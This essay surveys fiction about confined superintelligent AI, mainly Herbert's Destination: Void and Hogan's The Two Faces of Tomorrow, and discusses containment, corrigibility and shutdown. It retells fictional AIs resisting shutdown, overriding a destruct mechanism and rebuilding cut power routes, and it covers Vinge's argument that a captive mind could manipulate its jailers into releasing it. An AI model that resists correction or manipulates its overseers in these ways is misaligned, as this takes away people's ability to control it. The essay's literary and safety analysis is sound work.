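# Fiction about confined superintelligent AI and the problem of giving it restraint

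## Holding a powerful machine and making it good

Stories about confined superintelligent AI are a small, long-lived branch of science fiction. In them, people build a mind more capable than their own, keep it shut away, and then have to decide whether to trust it. The machine is usually a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Its makers want something from it, often badly, but they cannot tell from the way they built it whether it will be loyal or kind. Frank Herbert wrote one of these stories in 1965, and Max Harms published one in 2025. Those from the years between include novels, short stories, television episodes and some pieces by AI researchers.

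The worry about controlling thinking machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine that can think might think better than people do. Turing supposed that people might keep such machines "in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he still expected humanity to feel "greatly humbled". Later writers imagined machines that had their own views about being turned off.

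### Containment and restraint

The stories combine two problems, containment and restraint, that are easier to think about separately. Containment means keeping an AI from acting on the outside world, by distance, cut cables or software walls. Restraint is the AI's own disposition not to use its power against people. A dangerous AI needs strong containment, which matters much less if the AI has restraint, but people who rely on that restraint need to be right that it exists.

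Software walls come in two common forms. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a program can run without touching anything outside it. Web browsers use one so that the code on a web page can draw a game on the screen but cannot search the files on the disk. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a program inside it can interact only with the simulation. Someone who runs Windows in a window on an Apple laptop is using one. The processor, disk and network card that this copy of Windows detects are all software. A mind running in a virtual machine might take the simulation for the whole world, which is a large part of why novelists like the idea.

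A machine that is completely sealed off is useless, so its makers have to take answers from it and act on them, which gives it a way to affect the world outside. A machine with restraint wouldn't need to be confined, but its makers would have to know that the restraint was real. A year of good behavior in confinement wouldn't show this, because a machine that means well and one that wants to be let out would both behave well.

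Corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct, retrain or switch it off, would ease this problem, because makers who had misjudged the machine's character could still repair it. An AI's survival drive, its tendency to keep itself running, works against corrigibility, whether its makers built the drive in or the AI acquired it later. If the drive is strong, the machine has a reason to resist being switched off even if it bears nobody any ill will.

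### Why a design does not reveal a character

The machines in these stories are, more often than not, emergent minds, which arise from learning, evolution or complexity without a designer writing their character line by line. Reading the blueprints therefore doesn't settle the matter as it would for a thermostat, where an engineer can point to the rule that turns the heating on below a set temperature. A sheepdog's temperament is similar. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed by how well they worked sheep, but nobody specified the rest of the dogs' temperament, and some of them also try to herd children and bicycles.

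A learning machine's designers mainly specify how its parts connect and choose a procedure that adjusts the strengths of those connections whenever the machine does badly at its training task. The machine's character lies in the adjusted strengths, which may number in the billons and are not labelled with traits such as honesty. Two copies of the same design trained on different experience will behave differently, so the design alone does not determine a machine's character.

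A good training record doesn't prove that a machine is good either. Training rewards what the machine does in situations the trainers thought of, and quite different dispositions can produce the same behavior in those situations. For example, a machine that cares about people can act just like one that has learned that its trainers like it to seem caring. The difference appears only in a situation the training left out, such as the first time the machine could misbehave without consequences.

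I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, saw part of this early. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and hoped that his theory would make its behaviour "partly explicable". He declined to guess about the machines it would go on to design. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge went further. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that superhuman intelligence might well take its own researchers by surprise, and imagined them saying, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He also allowed that a large computer network might simply "wake up", in which case the mind would exist before anyone had thought of confining it.

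### Asimov's laws

The best-known attempt to write good character into a machine comes from fiction. In *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) has an engineer recite three rules that lie deep in every robot's brain. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule. And it "must protect its own existence" as long as this conflicts with neither of the other rules. Ranking restraint first, obedience second and survival third is sensible, but Asimov drew his plots from the ways this scheme goes wrong.

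In *Runaround*, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the selenium pool, and when they reach him he is reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. Powell works out that the cause is the robot's laws, which act on his brain as forces with definite strengths. Donovan gave the order casually, so the pull towards the pool is weak. Gas near the pool could corrode Speedy, and the manufacturer strengthened his model's self-protection because the model is as expensive as a battleship.

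The order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant force *O*, and the danger pushes him away with a force *D(r)* that grows as his distance *r* from the pool shrinks. He settles at the distance where *D(r) = O*, and the points at that distance form a circle round the pool. The engineers try throwing chemicals that make more of the gas. This raises *D*, so Speedy retreats, but the gas drifts off and he returns to his old circle. His duty to protect humans outranks both forces, so when Powell walks out into the lethal sunlight and calls that he is dying, Speedy leaves the circle and comes to get him.

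Two reasonable choices in the story left a robot unable to finish its job or abandon it, even though none of its laws was bad. A company protected a costly product, and a man gave the robot a routine order in a routine voice.

A smaller incident in the same scene bears more directly on control. The engineers have ridden out on two old robots, built to move only with a human rider because their makers feared a ban. When Powell is in danger, his robot sets off towards him without a rider and keeps coming after he orders it to stop. The law is working as intended, but people cannot call off a machine that ranks their safety above their orders. Jack Williamson took this idea to its extreme a few years later in the novel *The Humanoids*, whose robots exist "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take charge of every part of human life and lobotomise those who object.

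Asimov also imagined robots with motives that his laws of robotics did not cover. In his three-page story "First Law" (1956), a robot leaves Donovan in a storm on Titan to protect a small robot that it has built. In "Cal" (1991), a robot that has learned to write fiction hears its owner order a technician to make it duller, and decides to kill the owner. Both robots have the rule against harming humans, but each has acquired something it wants more than to obey that rule.

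### Good's condition and Vinge's doubts

Good was a scientist who read science fiction, and his writings show the problem of character getting harder. In 1959 he dealt with it in a sentence. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines would design better machines, that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings" (Good, 1959). Three years later, Good (1962) considered a selfish machine that might not want to design a better one to replace it, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

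Good's 1965 paper argues that an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote this sentence often leave out the condition, as an essay on Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made the point about docility, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then turned to a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one.

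Good's condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it. If the machine is docile enough to answer truthfully, most of the problem of controlling it is already solved. If it isn't, its answer is useless, and people may not be able to tell which case they are in. Docility is also a matter of character, so the condition puts restraint first and treats containment as a possible result. It does not include a way to make the machine docile.

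Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay and thought that Good had stopped short. Such a machine would not be anyone's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He was arguing against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had claimed that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use a superhuman machine's results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about their release.

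Vinge's thought experiment is convincing about the captive's advantage over its jailers, but less convincing that the captive would escape. The escape depends on jailers acting on advice they cannot check. If they ask only questions whose answers they can verify independently, the captive has less opportunity to manipulate them, though its answers are also less useful. Vinge offered an intuition about a clever captive, but did not show that it could escape through any channel of communication, however limited. He adds that a mind that is merely faster is the mild case, and that a mind of a higher kind would be stranger still. That would leave the jailers in a worse position, but it does not make his argument more rigorous.

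Vinge was willing to suppose that strict built-in rules would work, so his doubt about them is unrelated to Speedy's predicament. He thought that they would leave the machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that competing companies and governments would therefore build the dangerous kind. His argument depends on the assumption that making a machine safe greatly reduces its ability. A set of prohibitions might well do that. It is less clear that a kind disposition would, since an honest surgeon does not operate worse than a dishonest one. Vinge himself wrote that people still set the "initial conditions", and he thought that a mind built from nothing might turn out more benign than an enhanced human being, which he described as "based on fang and talon".

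### What makers may do to a mind

Novelists can stipulate that a machine feels or wants things, and then explore what its makers may justifiably do to it to keep themselves safe. Engineers can put that question off for as long as they doubt that the machine has a mind.

Containment then looks like imprisonment without a crime. The closest thing people ordinarily accept is quarantine, which confines someone for the harm they might cause, even though they have done nothing wrong. But most people expect a quarantine to be short and decent, and they expect the authorities to be truthful with the patient about it. A mind inside a virtual machine may get none of this. Its keepers can lie to it about the world it lives in, rewind it to repeat the same test a thousand times, and delete it afterwards.

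Shaping the machine's character seems kinder, but it raises its own problem. Powell remarks that the makers of the old robots built "good, healthy slave complexes into the damned machines", and each robot calls him Master. Vinge described Asimov's dream as a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities. If makers design a mind to enjoy servitude, its contentment is poor evidence that they treated it well. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one writer wondered whether people could design their successors "to think of themselves as human", which might offer them kinship or might be a convenient falsehood. In the makers' defence, parents also form the characters of children who never agreed to it, and no mind chooses the values it starts with. It seems to matter more whose good the shaping serves and whether the mind may later revise what it was given.

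If the machine could kill everyone, it is hard to argue that its makers should release it out of courtesy. But they chose to build it, and people who create a dilemma have less claim to the excuse that it left them no good options.

Good also had a principle for this, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful but admitted that it was very hard to explain how following it would serve one's self-interest. A confined superintelligence makes this even harder to explain, because the machine is weaker than its keepers while confined but would be far stronger if it escaped.

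### What a story can show

A story can show that something is possible by laying out believable steps that lead to it, so one worked case of failure is enough to refute the claim that a set of rules is foolproof. A story can also set two duties against each other in a case specific enough to argue about. *Runaround* does both. The information systems scholar Roger Clarke read Asimov's robot stories this way, setting aside their literary merit and treating them as "an exercise in thinking through the ramifications of a design".

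A story is no guide to how often such a failure would happen, because the author chose the ending. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes largely from films, television and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. Bostrom asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an end may be much more likely than an invasion that heroes repel, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommended giving dull hypotheses more credence and exciting ones less. He offered all this as a supposition and did not measure the effect.

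Stories about confined AI clearly show the need to correct for fiction's bias toward good plots. A machine that asks to leave, is refused, answers questions for thirty years and is then unplugged makes a poor plot. Few such stories would be published, so the large number of escape stories is not evidence about how well confinement works. This offers little reassurance, because fiction also rarely depicts dull disasters, such as a company connecting an unguarded machine to the outside world because a customer asked. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias might raise the estimated total probability of catastrophe. Language models now learn from text that includes these stories, and whether this changes how they behave is a question for experiment.

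## Destination: Void, an artificial mind built in deep space

Frank Herbert, who wrote *Dune*, published his story about a confined machine in 1965, the same year as Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. It ran in *Galaxy* magazine that August as "Do I Wake or Dream?" and became the novel *Destination: Void* in 1966. Herbert published a revised version in 1978. In the story, the directors of a research project on the Moon want an artificial consciousness but fear what they will get, so they arrange for a spaceship crew to build it on the way out of the solar system.

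The project directors in Herbert's novel are afraid because an earlier attempt succeeded. Researchers on an island in Puget Sound, in Washington State, built a conscious machine and had time to send out the words "Rogue consciousness!" The machine killed the laboratory staff, fired beams into the surrounding countryside and finally took the island, leaving open water. Nobody knows where the island went or why the machine attacked its makers, so the directors can't correct the mistake in the next design. Instead, they have moved the work to deep space. They have already sent out six ships with cloned crews, and all six failed. The novel follows the seventh, the *Earthling*.

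### A ship that its builders expect to fail

The *Earthling* is supposedly taking colonists to a planet of the star Tau Ceti. A human brain, taken from a deformed infant and raised as part of the ship, runs it much as it would run a body. When the story opens, three such brains have failed in succession and three of the six crew members are dead. The survivors wake a replacement from cold sleep, making a crew of four: Bickel, an engineer; Timberlake, who looks after life support; Prudence Weygand, a doctor who also does the mathematics; and Raja Flattery, the chaplain and psychiatrist. They can fly the ship by hand, but it wears them out. They could also slow down and leave their descendants to finish the journey. Bickel rejects that and starts building a conscious mind in the ship's computer.

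The directors planned all of this. *Frank Herbert* (O'Reilly, 1981), a critical study of the novelist, describes how they deceived the crew. Tau Ceti has no habitable planet. The directors expected the brains to break down and programmed the ship for one disaster after another. The project cloned the crew from criminals, raised them in isolation on the Moon, and implanted a compulsion in Bickel that prevents him from thinking of turning back.

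When experts at the moon base worked on the problem in safety, their attention kept wandering, as if they didn't want to look at it. So the directors decided that people would concentrate only if failure meant death. They also believed that frustration sharpens awareness, so each ship had to have a constant "coefficient of frustration", supplied by faulty machinery and other people.

The lies also make the ship harder to run. Prudence has orders to provoke Bickel, and she knows some of the emergencies are deliberate. She is at the controls when the temperature rises in a tank where about four hundred colonists are asleep, and she panics. The directors had told her the emergencies would be just severe enough to keep her reactions sharp. She begins to wonder whether somebody else aboard has orders to work on her. When the ship later gains speed for no known reason, she can't tell whether that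 is part of the plan. Timberlake becomes afraid to look into the tanks in case they are empty.

### Distance as containment

A mind that goes wrong in deep space can kill only the people with it. Flattery hints at this when he asks Prudence why she thinks the project is so happy to send them far away, and the question frightens her. The machine's builders have to be near it, so distance shifts the danger onto them without making the machine any safer. The *Earthling* also carries two thousand adults and a thousand human embryos in its tanks. In *The Jesus Incident*, the 1979 sequel by Herbert and the poet Bill Ransom, Flattery remembers the clones as "cheap flesh" for explosions that would not harm anyone uncloned.

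What happened at Puget Sound is a strong argument for doing this work far from cities, but not for lying to the crew. A test pilot takes a comparable risk, but knows about it and can refuse. The colonists don't even help with the engineering. They are there mainly to make the voyage believable, and Flattery suspects that the project supplied them so carefully out of guilt. In the directors' defence, researchers who were safe and knew what they were doing had already failed, so the directors may have needed the lie to get their machine. But the clones had no stake in whether they got it.

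Distance also weakens the directors' control over the work. Messages take time to arrive, and Bickel's rewiring scrambles one so badly that the crew can't tell whether it is an order to stop. "As long as we don't know, we don't have to obey," Bickel says. When they recover more of the message, it turns out to include an order to choose a colonist by lot and install that person's brain in the ship. Timberlake refuses because the project implanted in him a compulsion to protect the colonists. The compulsion blocks the project's own order, much as the old robot in *Runaround* kept coming even though Powell had told it to stop.

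Bickel also builds a smaller barrier inside the ship. He connects his test device, which he calls the Ox, to the main computer through a one-way link so that a failed experiment can't damage the computer. But the directors wanted a conscious machine more than they wanted the crew to test it safely. They have hidden other connections in the wiring, so the experiments go straight into the computer that keeps everyone alive.

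Even distance is doubtful protection for Earth, because it works only against a mind that can't cross it. The machine in Puget Sound had already left and taken an island with it. At the end of the novel, the new mind takes the *Earthling* to Tau Ceti almost instantly, and it could presumably have gone to Earth instead.

### The man with the destruct button

The directors leave Flattery to deal with what they can't control from the Moon. He knows the real purpose of the voyage and has a secret terminal from which he watches the mood of the ship and crew. He also has two hidden triggers, one on his console and one in a sacred picture in his quarters. Either will open the airlocks and set off explosives. He must use one if Moonbase sends the phrase "arbitrary turn-back command", or sooner if he decides the ship has become too dangerous.

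The head of the project calls Flattery a "primary fuse", but unlike a fuse, which blows at a known current, Flattery has to recognize a dangerous mind when nobody can tell him what one looks like. According to O'Reilly, the project gave him a compulsion to destroy the ship on the slightest pretext. This makes him less likely to wait too long, but more likely to kill three thousand people over a false alarm. The directors did not expect the clones to survive anyway ("Win, lose or draw—we were supposed to die," Flattery recalls in the sequel), so they could accept that error.

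The button also has a design flaw, because it works only if the machine it is supposed to destroy obeys it. Pressing it starts a program in the ship's computer, and the computer then carries out the destruction. James P. Hogan later wrote a novel about testing an off switch on a space station, but Herbert's crew learn whether theirs works only when Flattery uses it.

### Building something they cannot define

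Scientists at the moon base had defined consciousness as pure awareness. Bickel asks what awareness is when there is nothing to be aware of, and proposes that consciousness is a relationship, which he later explains as one between a universe that acts on us and someone who experiences it. Prudence thinks he is describing the self, but he won't accept the word. While he is away, the other three suggest that consciousness needs a goal, and Prudence points out that the word already assumes "a self to be conscious". Bickel had told them earlier that they might never define consciousness, but that this "doesn't mean we can't reproduce it". He has been listening to their discussion, and demands to know how any of it will help him build a single circuit.

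The discussion leads the crew to think that the ship's three brains died from having to cope with too many nerve signals. The brains had orders to stay conscious and alert at all times, and Bickel suspects that they obeyed literally. People ignore most of the signals that reach their nerves, but a brain that could never let its attention drop would have to deal with far more of them.

Bickel wants a conscious machine because fixed rules would have to cover every possible danger, and nobody can list them all. He even adds random interference so that the machine's responses aren't completely predetermined. A machine that can handle unforeseen situations will also sometimes act in ways its makers didn't expect, which makes its character more important.

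*Herbert's Wake* (2020), a blog post about the magazine version, calls it silly to think that a ship needs a conscious brain, since a thermostat controls a house's temperature without one. The objection is fair for routine operation, but Bickel is worried about emergencies for which nobody has written a rule. His argument is weak where it assumes that only a conscious mind could improvise. The ability to solve new problems may be separate from the capacity to experience anything, and if so, the crew could have repaired the ship without creating something that can suffer.

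### Whether it can have a conscience

Flattery asks what will happen once the machine is conscious, and Bickel supposes that it will be like a newborn baby. Flattery replies that no baby was ever born with everything in a ship's main computer. Bickel answers that babies have instincts and that people train them "into humanity". But the machine inherits no instincts, and a crew struggling to keep a failing ship running has no time to raise it like a child.

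Bickel tries to give the machine a sense of guilt. As O'Reilly describes the experiment, Bickel sets it to look for information about death and lets it fill the gaps by killing an animal embryo in the tanks. Bickel thinks of guilt as a barrier that the machine has to get past. This is an odd way to teach a conscience, because a conscience is supposed to hold people back, and here killing helps complete the task. Sparing the embryo wouldn't prove much either, since the machine might not care about the missing information. In the magazine version, Bickel asks the others to take extreme care until he has removed the "killer program", and *Herbert's Wake* doubts that he ever gets the chance.

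### The waking and the demand

Bickel's last idea is to copy a mind without understanding it. He links his own brain to the computer and subjects both to the same bursts of signals, hoping that his pattern of activity will transfer to the computer. The computer announces, "The universe has no center," and shuts itself off. While the others argue about whether to turn it back on, Flattery presses the button. A capsule leaves for Earth with the research results, and the ship has ten minutes left.

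The computer becomes conscious instead of carrying out the program. It had lacked a sense of being a separate individual, and it gains one from knowing that it could die. It takes the ship to Tau Ceti, makes a habitable planet there, and begins waking the colonists. Then it tells the crew, "You must decide how you will worship Me."

The new mind shows a good deal of restraint but is not corrigible. It spares the people who have just tried to kill it and gives them somewhere to live. However, it has overridden their only means of stopping it, so their safety depends on its continuing to want them safe.

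The demand seems to come from the crew themselves. O'Reilly argues that Bickel's hidden wish for a protector went into the machine along with the rest of his mind, and that Flattery's monitoring equipment let the machine pick up Flattery's prayers. *Herbert's Wake* gives Flattery a larger role, saying that he left a religious and ethical imprint on the computer over several years. On that reading, his influence saves the crew, although the computer nearly kills in self-defence when it discovers that he can kill it.

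In *The Jesus Incident*, the mind, now called Ship, has replayed human history many times in the hope that people will work out what it means by its demand for worship. It is ready to destroy them all if they fail once more on a hostile planet called Pandora. In O'Reilly's account, a poet finally concludes that Ship only wanted people to find their own humanity and live up to it. Ship's aim sounds kind, but its plan to kill everyone for failing shows little restraint. Ship then leaves, and two more sequels, *The Lazarus Effect* (1983) and *The Ascension Factor* (1988), follow the people who remain on Pandora.

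### Whether pressure can choose a character

The plot implies that pressure can produce a mind but can't determine its character. The first claim is weak even within the novel, since six earlier crews faced the same threat of death and failed. *Herbert's Wake* also points out that years of preparation had already brought the computer close to consciousness, so Bickel only triggered it.

Herbert makes a better case about character. The crew will die if the ship fails, so they need something that works, and Bickel's only test is "if it works, that's the answer." A kind mind and a cruel one could both pass it. But the pressure makes a hostile mind more likely, since a mind that wakes because someone is trying to kill it has good reason to regard people as enemies.

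It spares them anyway, apparently because of what it took from Bickel and Flattery. If so, the directors had some influence over its character because they chose the people it would learn from. They chose Bickel for his drive, and Flattery calls him a "direct authoritarian violent man". A gentler engineer might have made it gentler, but nobody could have been sure. Bickel admits that he doesn't know whether he is copying everything in the human model, and traits that are harmless in an engineer may be harmful in something that can make planets.

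### Editions and critics

According to a review on Fantasy Literature, Herbert partly rewrote the book for the 1978 edition, before he and Ransom began the sequels. The magazine version already had the parts of the plot that bear on containment, including the expendable clones, the earlier failures, Flattery's orders to kill the computer and the closing demand for worship. Some of the wording differs between printings. O'Reilly quotes Flattery on "Frankenstein's poor zombie", but the text Baen publishes has "Frankenstein's poor monster".

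Critics have mostly found the book hard to read. *Herbert's Wake* collects several early verdicts. Judith Merril wrote in 1967 that much of the novel was "unreadable", and Charles N. Brown called it "dull and talky" in 1979. Neal Wilgus compared it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer HAL kills members of its crew to carry out its mission. In Herbert's novel, the people who planned the mission arranged the deaths. Urban Honking's *Destination* (2010) describes the novel as a "claustrophobic parlor drama". O'Reilly complained that the plot was skeletal and that two of the four characters often speak only to interrupt Bickel's train of thought, but he thought the ideas were strong enough to make the novel a partial success.

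## The Two Faces of Tomorrow, a test of whether a machine can be switched off

In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a government wants to know whether an off switch would work before it needs one, whereas Herbert's crew first tried theirs in an emergency. Its scientists build a machine designed to keep itself running, put it in charge of a space station and try to switch it off. Hogan had trained as an engineer and was working for a computer manufacturer when he became a novelist. He planned the test in enough detail, including a rule for deciding who has won, that a reader can check whether it would prove anything.

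### An accident on the Moon

In the novel's mid-21st century, a computer network called TITAN manages most of what people depend on, both on Earth and on the Moon. Some engineers on the Moon request the removal of a ridge. As readers retell it on the Goodreads page for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the operator gives the job top priority and, when the computer asks about constraints, replies, "No, just get rid of it!" Bulldozers could do the job, but the computer finds that it can finish sooner by pelting the ridge with rocks from a mass driver, a launcher that normally hurls cargo off the Moon, and it almost kills five men near the site.

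TITAN does what the operator asked for. It has no malice toward these men, but it lacks the knowledge that nobody would want the job done that way. A human contractor would have checked that the site was empty without being told to.

The designers had given TITAN a set of learning programs called HESPER, which look for connections between things that earlier programs treated separately. They are alarmed because nobody expected HESPER to connect clearing land with the mass driver. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who helped develop the technology, had been sure three years earlier that nothing could go wrong with it.

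Hogan may owe this part of the story to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. A Goodreads reader says Hogan consulted Minsky and learned from him that a program can carry out its instructions in ways that surprise the person who wrote them. A LibraryThing reader also mentions Hogan's acknowledgement of Minsky, and thinks TITAN resembles the theory in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* that intelligence comes from many simple processes working together. Minsky didn't publish that book until 1986, so any influence must have come through conversation or his earlier work.

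Hogan and Minsky were still talking years later. In Tangent Online's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, the interviewer describes how Hogan took an idea about virtual reality to Minsky, who paced his living room and exclaimed, "By God, Hogan, this just might work!" The idea was for a different novel, *Realtime Interrupt*, which Baen later reprinted with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* as *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan, 2015). Minsky also co-wrote an AI novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), the only one that SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin* entry lists. None of this shows whether Minsky had anything to do with the test at the centre of Hogan's plot.

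### Why TITAN might want to survive

After the accident, the government could remove HESPER. But the work TITAN manages keeps getting more complicated, and according to a Daily Kos plot summary, the older software would cause more and more bottlenecks. The government could instead make TITAN more intelligent, so that it has the common sense it lacked on the Moon. Dyer's group in New York is working on this with Hector, a simulated character in a simulated world who can't yet fry an egg.

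A more intelligent TITAN might acquire a survival drive, even if nobody built one into it. Dyer's colleagues reason that if TITAN developed an overriding purpose, it would soon work out that it had to keep existing to achieve it. A Goodreads reader compares this to the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in *Human Compatible*, a book the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2019, forty years after Hogan made the same argument.

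TITAN could be dangerous without hating people or even knowing that they exist. The LibraryThing reader points out that it would only have to discover by experiment that some harmful action helped it achieve a goal. For example, it might find that it has fewer interruptions when the doors to its power stations stay locked, without knowing that people had been coming through them.

### Dyer's proposal

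In the Baen Books text, Dyer remembers that researchers once moved some biological work to a space station because a leak from a laboratory on Earth would have been too dangerous. He suggests to Hoestler, a senior colleague, that they do the same with a much more advanced version of TITAN. They could take over one of the giant stations being built as space colonies, with towns, farms, rivers and industry, and let the computer run everything on it. They would see what TITAN might turn into over the next hundred years, and if the computer did something terrible, it would happen far from Earth.

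Hoestler objects that they might wait years for this computer to develop a survival drive. Even if it never did, that wouldn't prove that TITAN couldn't. They have already assumed the worst, that TITAN could develop one, and they need to know what it could do if it did.

Dyer answers that they can build the drive in instead of waiting. They don't have to wait for the computer to see people as a threat either. "We attack it!" he says. Hoestler is incredulous but can't find anything wrong with the idea, and within the hour he recommends it to others.

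The project names the station Janus, after the Roman god with two faces, and calls its computer system Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt. The planners see Janus as a model of a future in which machines will be people's slaves, and they think the name suits it.

### Teaching Spartacus that it can lose power

A computer that has never lost power has no reason to protect its power supply. The crew could switch Spartacus off on the first morning, but they would learn nothing. They want to find out how well it defends itself once it knows that it is vulnerable. To teach it that, they have to switch it off and then on again, because it can't think while it is off.

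Dyer's colleague Kim leads the group that writes the software for this. When the power returns, Spartacus will notice that it had stopped running, which will make it curious and slightly concerned. The crew will then switch parts of it off and on until it starts experimenting with ways to stop the interruptions. The planners think the test is realistic because power cuts also happen on Earth, and a network with a survival drive might mistake an ordinary one for an attack.

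Spartacus also needs a way to defend itself. The buildings on Janus are made of panels that contain their own wiring and switches, so if people cut one connection, Spartacus can choose from billions of other routes. It has repair drones, and factories that can make whatever the drones need.

Frank Wescott, a programmer on the team, thinks the project is a waste of money. He argues that the computer can't stop people from cutting its power if the switch is worked by hand, and that they don't need an army and a private world to prove that. Dyer wants him on the project anyway, because he thinks people who agree with one another waste their time reinforcing their prejudices.

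In the chapter that Baen Books publishes, another scientist, Fred Hayes, gives a demonstration. A computer across the room controls a machine that makes small metal parts. Hayes starts the machine and invites his colleagues to stop it. One of them removes an electronic component. A drone flies out of what looked like a shelf, installs a new one and goes back.

Wescott then tries to outwit the drones. He removes a component and disconnects the cable the computer uses to diagnose faults, so that replacing the component won't be enough. One drone plugs itself into a test socket, another inspects the machine with its cameras, and a third reconnects the cable. He throws a cable in the trash, and a drone fits a new one. He unbolts the motor, which he can barely lift, and something like a small forklift fetches a spare. He puts an axe through the wiring and tries to jam the drones' radio signals,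 but neither works.

He finally wins by switching off the computer that controls the drones. But TITAN consists of thousands of computers in different places, and if he had switched one off, another would have taken over.

The demonstration weakens Wescott's argument about the switch, because a switch is only useful if nothing can build a way round it. It does less to weaken his other argument, that people can always break a machine in ways that only people can fix. The drones succeed partly because the laboratory has a spare motor on a shelf and someone designed the machine so that drones could repair it. Wescott might reasonably ask why anyone would give Spartacus those advantages. Dyer replies that the drones represent the greater control over resources that future systems will have anyway.

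### The shutdown plan

Melvin Krantz, who presents the strategy to the officers, wants to shut down only part of Spartacus. In the briefing that Baen Books publishes, he compares the network to a brain, which can keep a sleeping person's body going while its higher functions are inactive. On Janus, central computers called Super-Primaries perform the higher functions. If people can always turn these off, they can stop Spartacus from planning while it keeps running the station's basic services.

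Krantz expects the contest to get worse in stages, and the officers keep asking him what happens if the next measure fails.

| If Spartacus does this | People respond like this | Could they do it on Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Reroutes power to a Super-Primary that they have cut off | Break the power line at a substation that they work by hand | Yes |
| Sends drones to build a bypass around the break | Tear out the bypass, and keep doing so | Yes |
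| Keeps people and their drones away from the equipment | Force their way in with destroyer drones and other weapons | Yes |
| Attacks, and gets the better of them | Cut all its power with hand-operated switches | Yes |
| Stays on in spite of that | Declare Emergency Orange, in which ships destroy the station's solar receivers with missiles | No |
| Survives because the missile attack fails | Declare Emergency Red and evacuate | No |

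If Spartacus only repairs the damage and never tries to prevent it, the experiment ends early and people have won. Krantz is sure a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than drones can put it back together. If people have to cut all of Spartacus's power, a separate fusion plant will keep life-support running. The planners would still count that as a win, because they believe they could build the same safeguards on Earth.

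Spartacus wins if it forces the people testing it to use a measure that they couldn't use on Earth. The government would then have to conclude that it can't make a more intelligent TITAN safe.

This is a better arrangement than Flattery's button in Herbert's novel, which relied on the ship's computer to carry out its own destruction. Spartacus has no control over the hand-operated switches, and the missile ships aren't on the station. The ships also fire automatically if they lose contact with Janus. Dyer would rather risk an unnecessary attack on the solar receivers than have the ships wait for a request that nobody can send.

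Krantz becomes irritable when a colonel asks whether Spartacus might attack people. He thinks it is very unlikely even to come to see people as adversaries. The LibraryThing reader found the planners' expectations far too conservative and wondered whether any of them read science fiction.

### What happens on Janus

According to Daily Kos, the people who move to Janus at first find living with Spartacus rather pleasant. Then they start to interfere with it. Yukinobu Hoshino later adapted the novel as a comic, and a blurb on hobbyDB's page for *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow 04* describes how the conflict begins. Dyer turns off one of the main power supplies, but Spartacus finds another route, and when he closes the routes, it builds more. He then physically disconnects the system, and it sends drones to reconnect it.

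Up to this point Spartacus has behaved as Krantz said it might. But it doesn't understand what is happening, and only gradually realizes that something outside it is causing the trouble. Once it starts dealing with the cause, people begin to die. The general in command, Mark Linsay, ignores Dyer's advice about how to defend the station, and Dyer turns out to be right. Linsay's final assault saves lives but doesn't achieve its main purpose.

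According to a Goodreads reader, the president has also had a nuclear bomb hidden on Janus, which the briefing didn't mention and most of the people there don't know about. As the fighting gets worse, setting it off begins to look sensible.

Spartacus ends the fight by coming to see people as fellow intelligences, according to the LibraryThing reader, and this puts off the explosion. Hogan prepares for this ending with Hector, who protects his dog in the simulation. The people on Janus also have to change their minds. Another LibraryThing reader found the ending slightly hard to believe because a career soldier has to trust a scientific theory over his own common sense.

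By the planners' rule, Spartacus has won, because people who are thinking about blowing up the station are well past anything they could do to TITAN on Earth. The government should therefore leave TITAN as it is. Yet the LibraryThing reader describes the future that follows as even brighter than the peace and plenty TITAN had already brought, and a Goodreads reader says the world's leaders accept Dyer's view that a self-aware computer should run things.

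Hogan's characters seem to accept Spartacus because it has stopped wanting to hurt them. They may be right, but the test was about whether people could switch the machine off. In a 1999 review, also titled *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, TC complained that the fight takes over so quickly that Hogan never answers the question he began with. The characters end up with a friendly machine that they can't control, whereas I. J. Good had wanted one docile enough to explain how to control it.

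### Whether the test is fair

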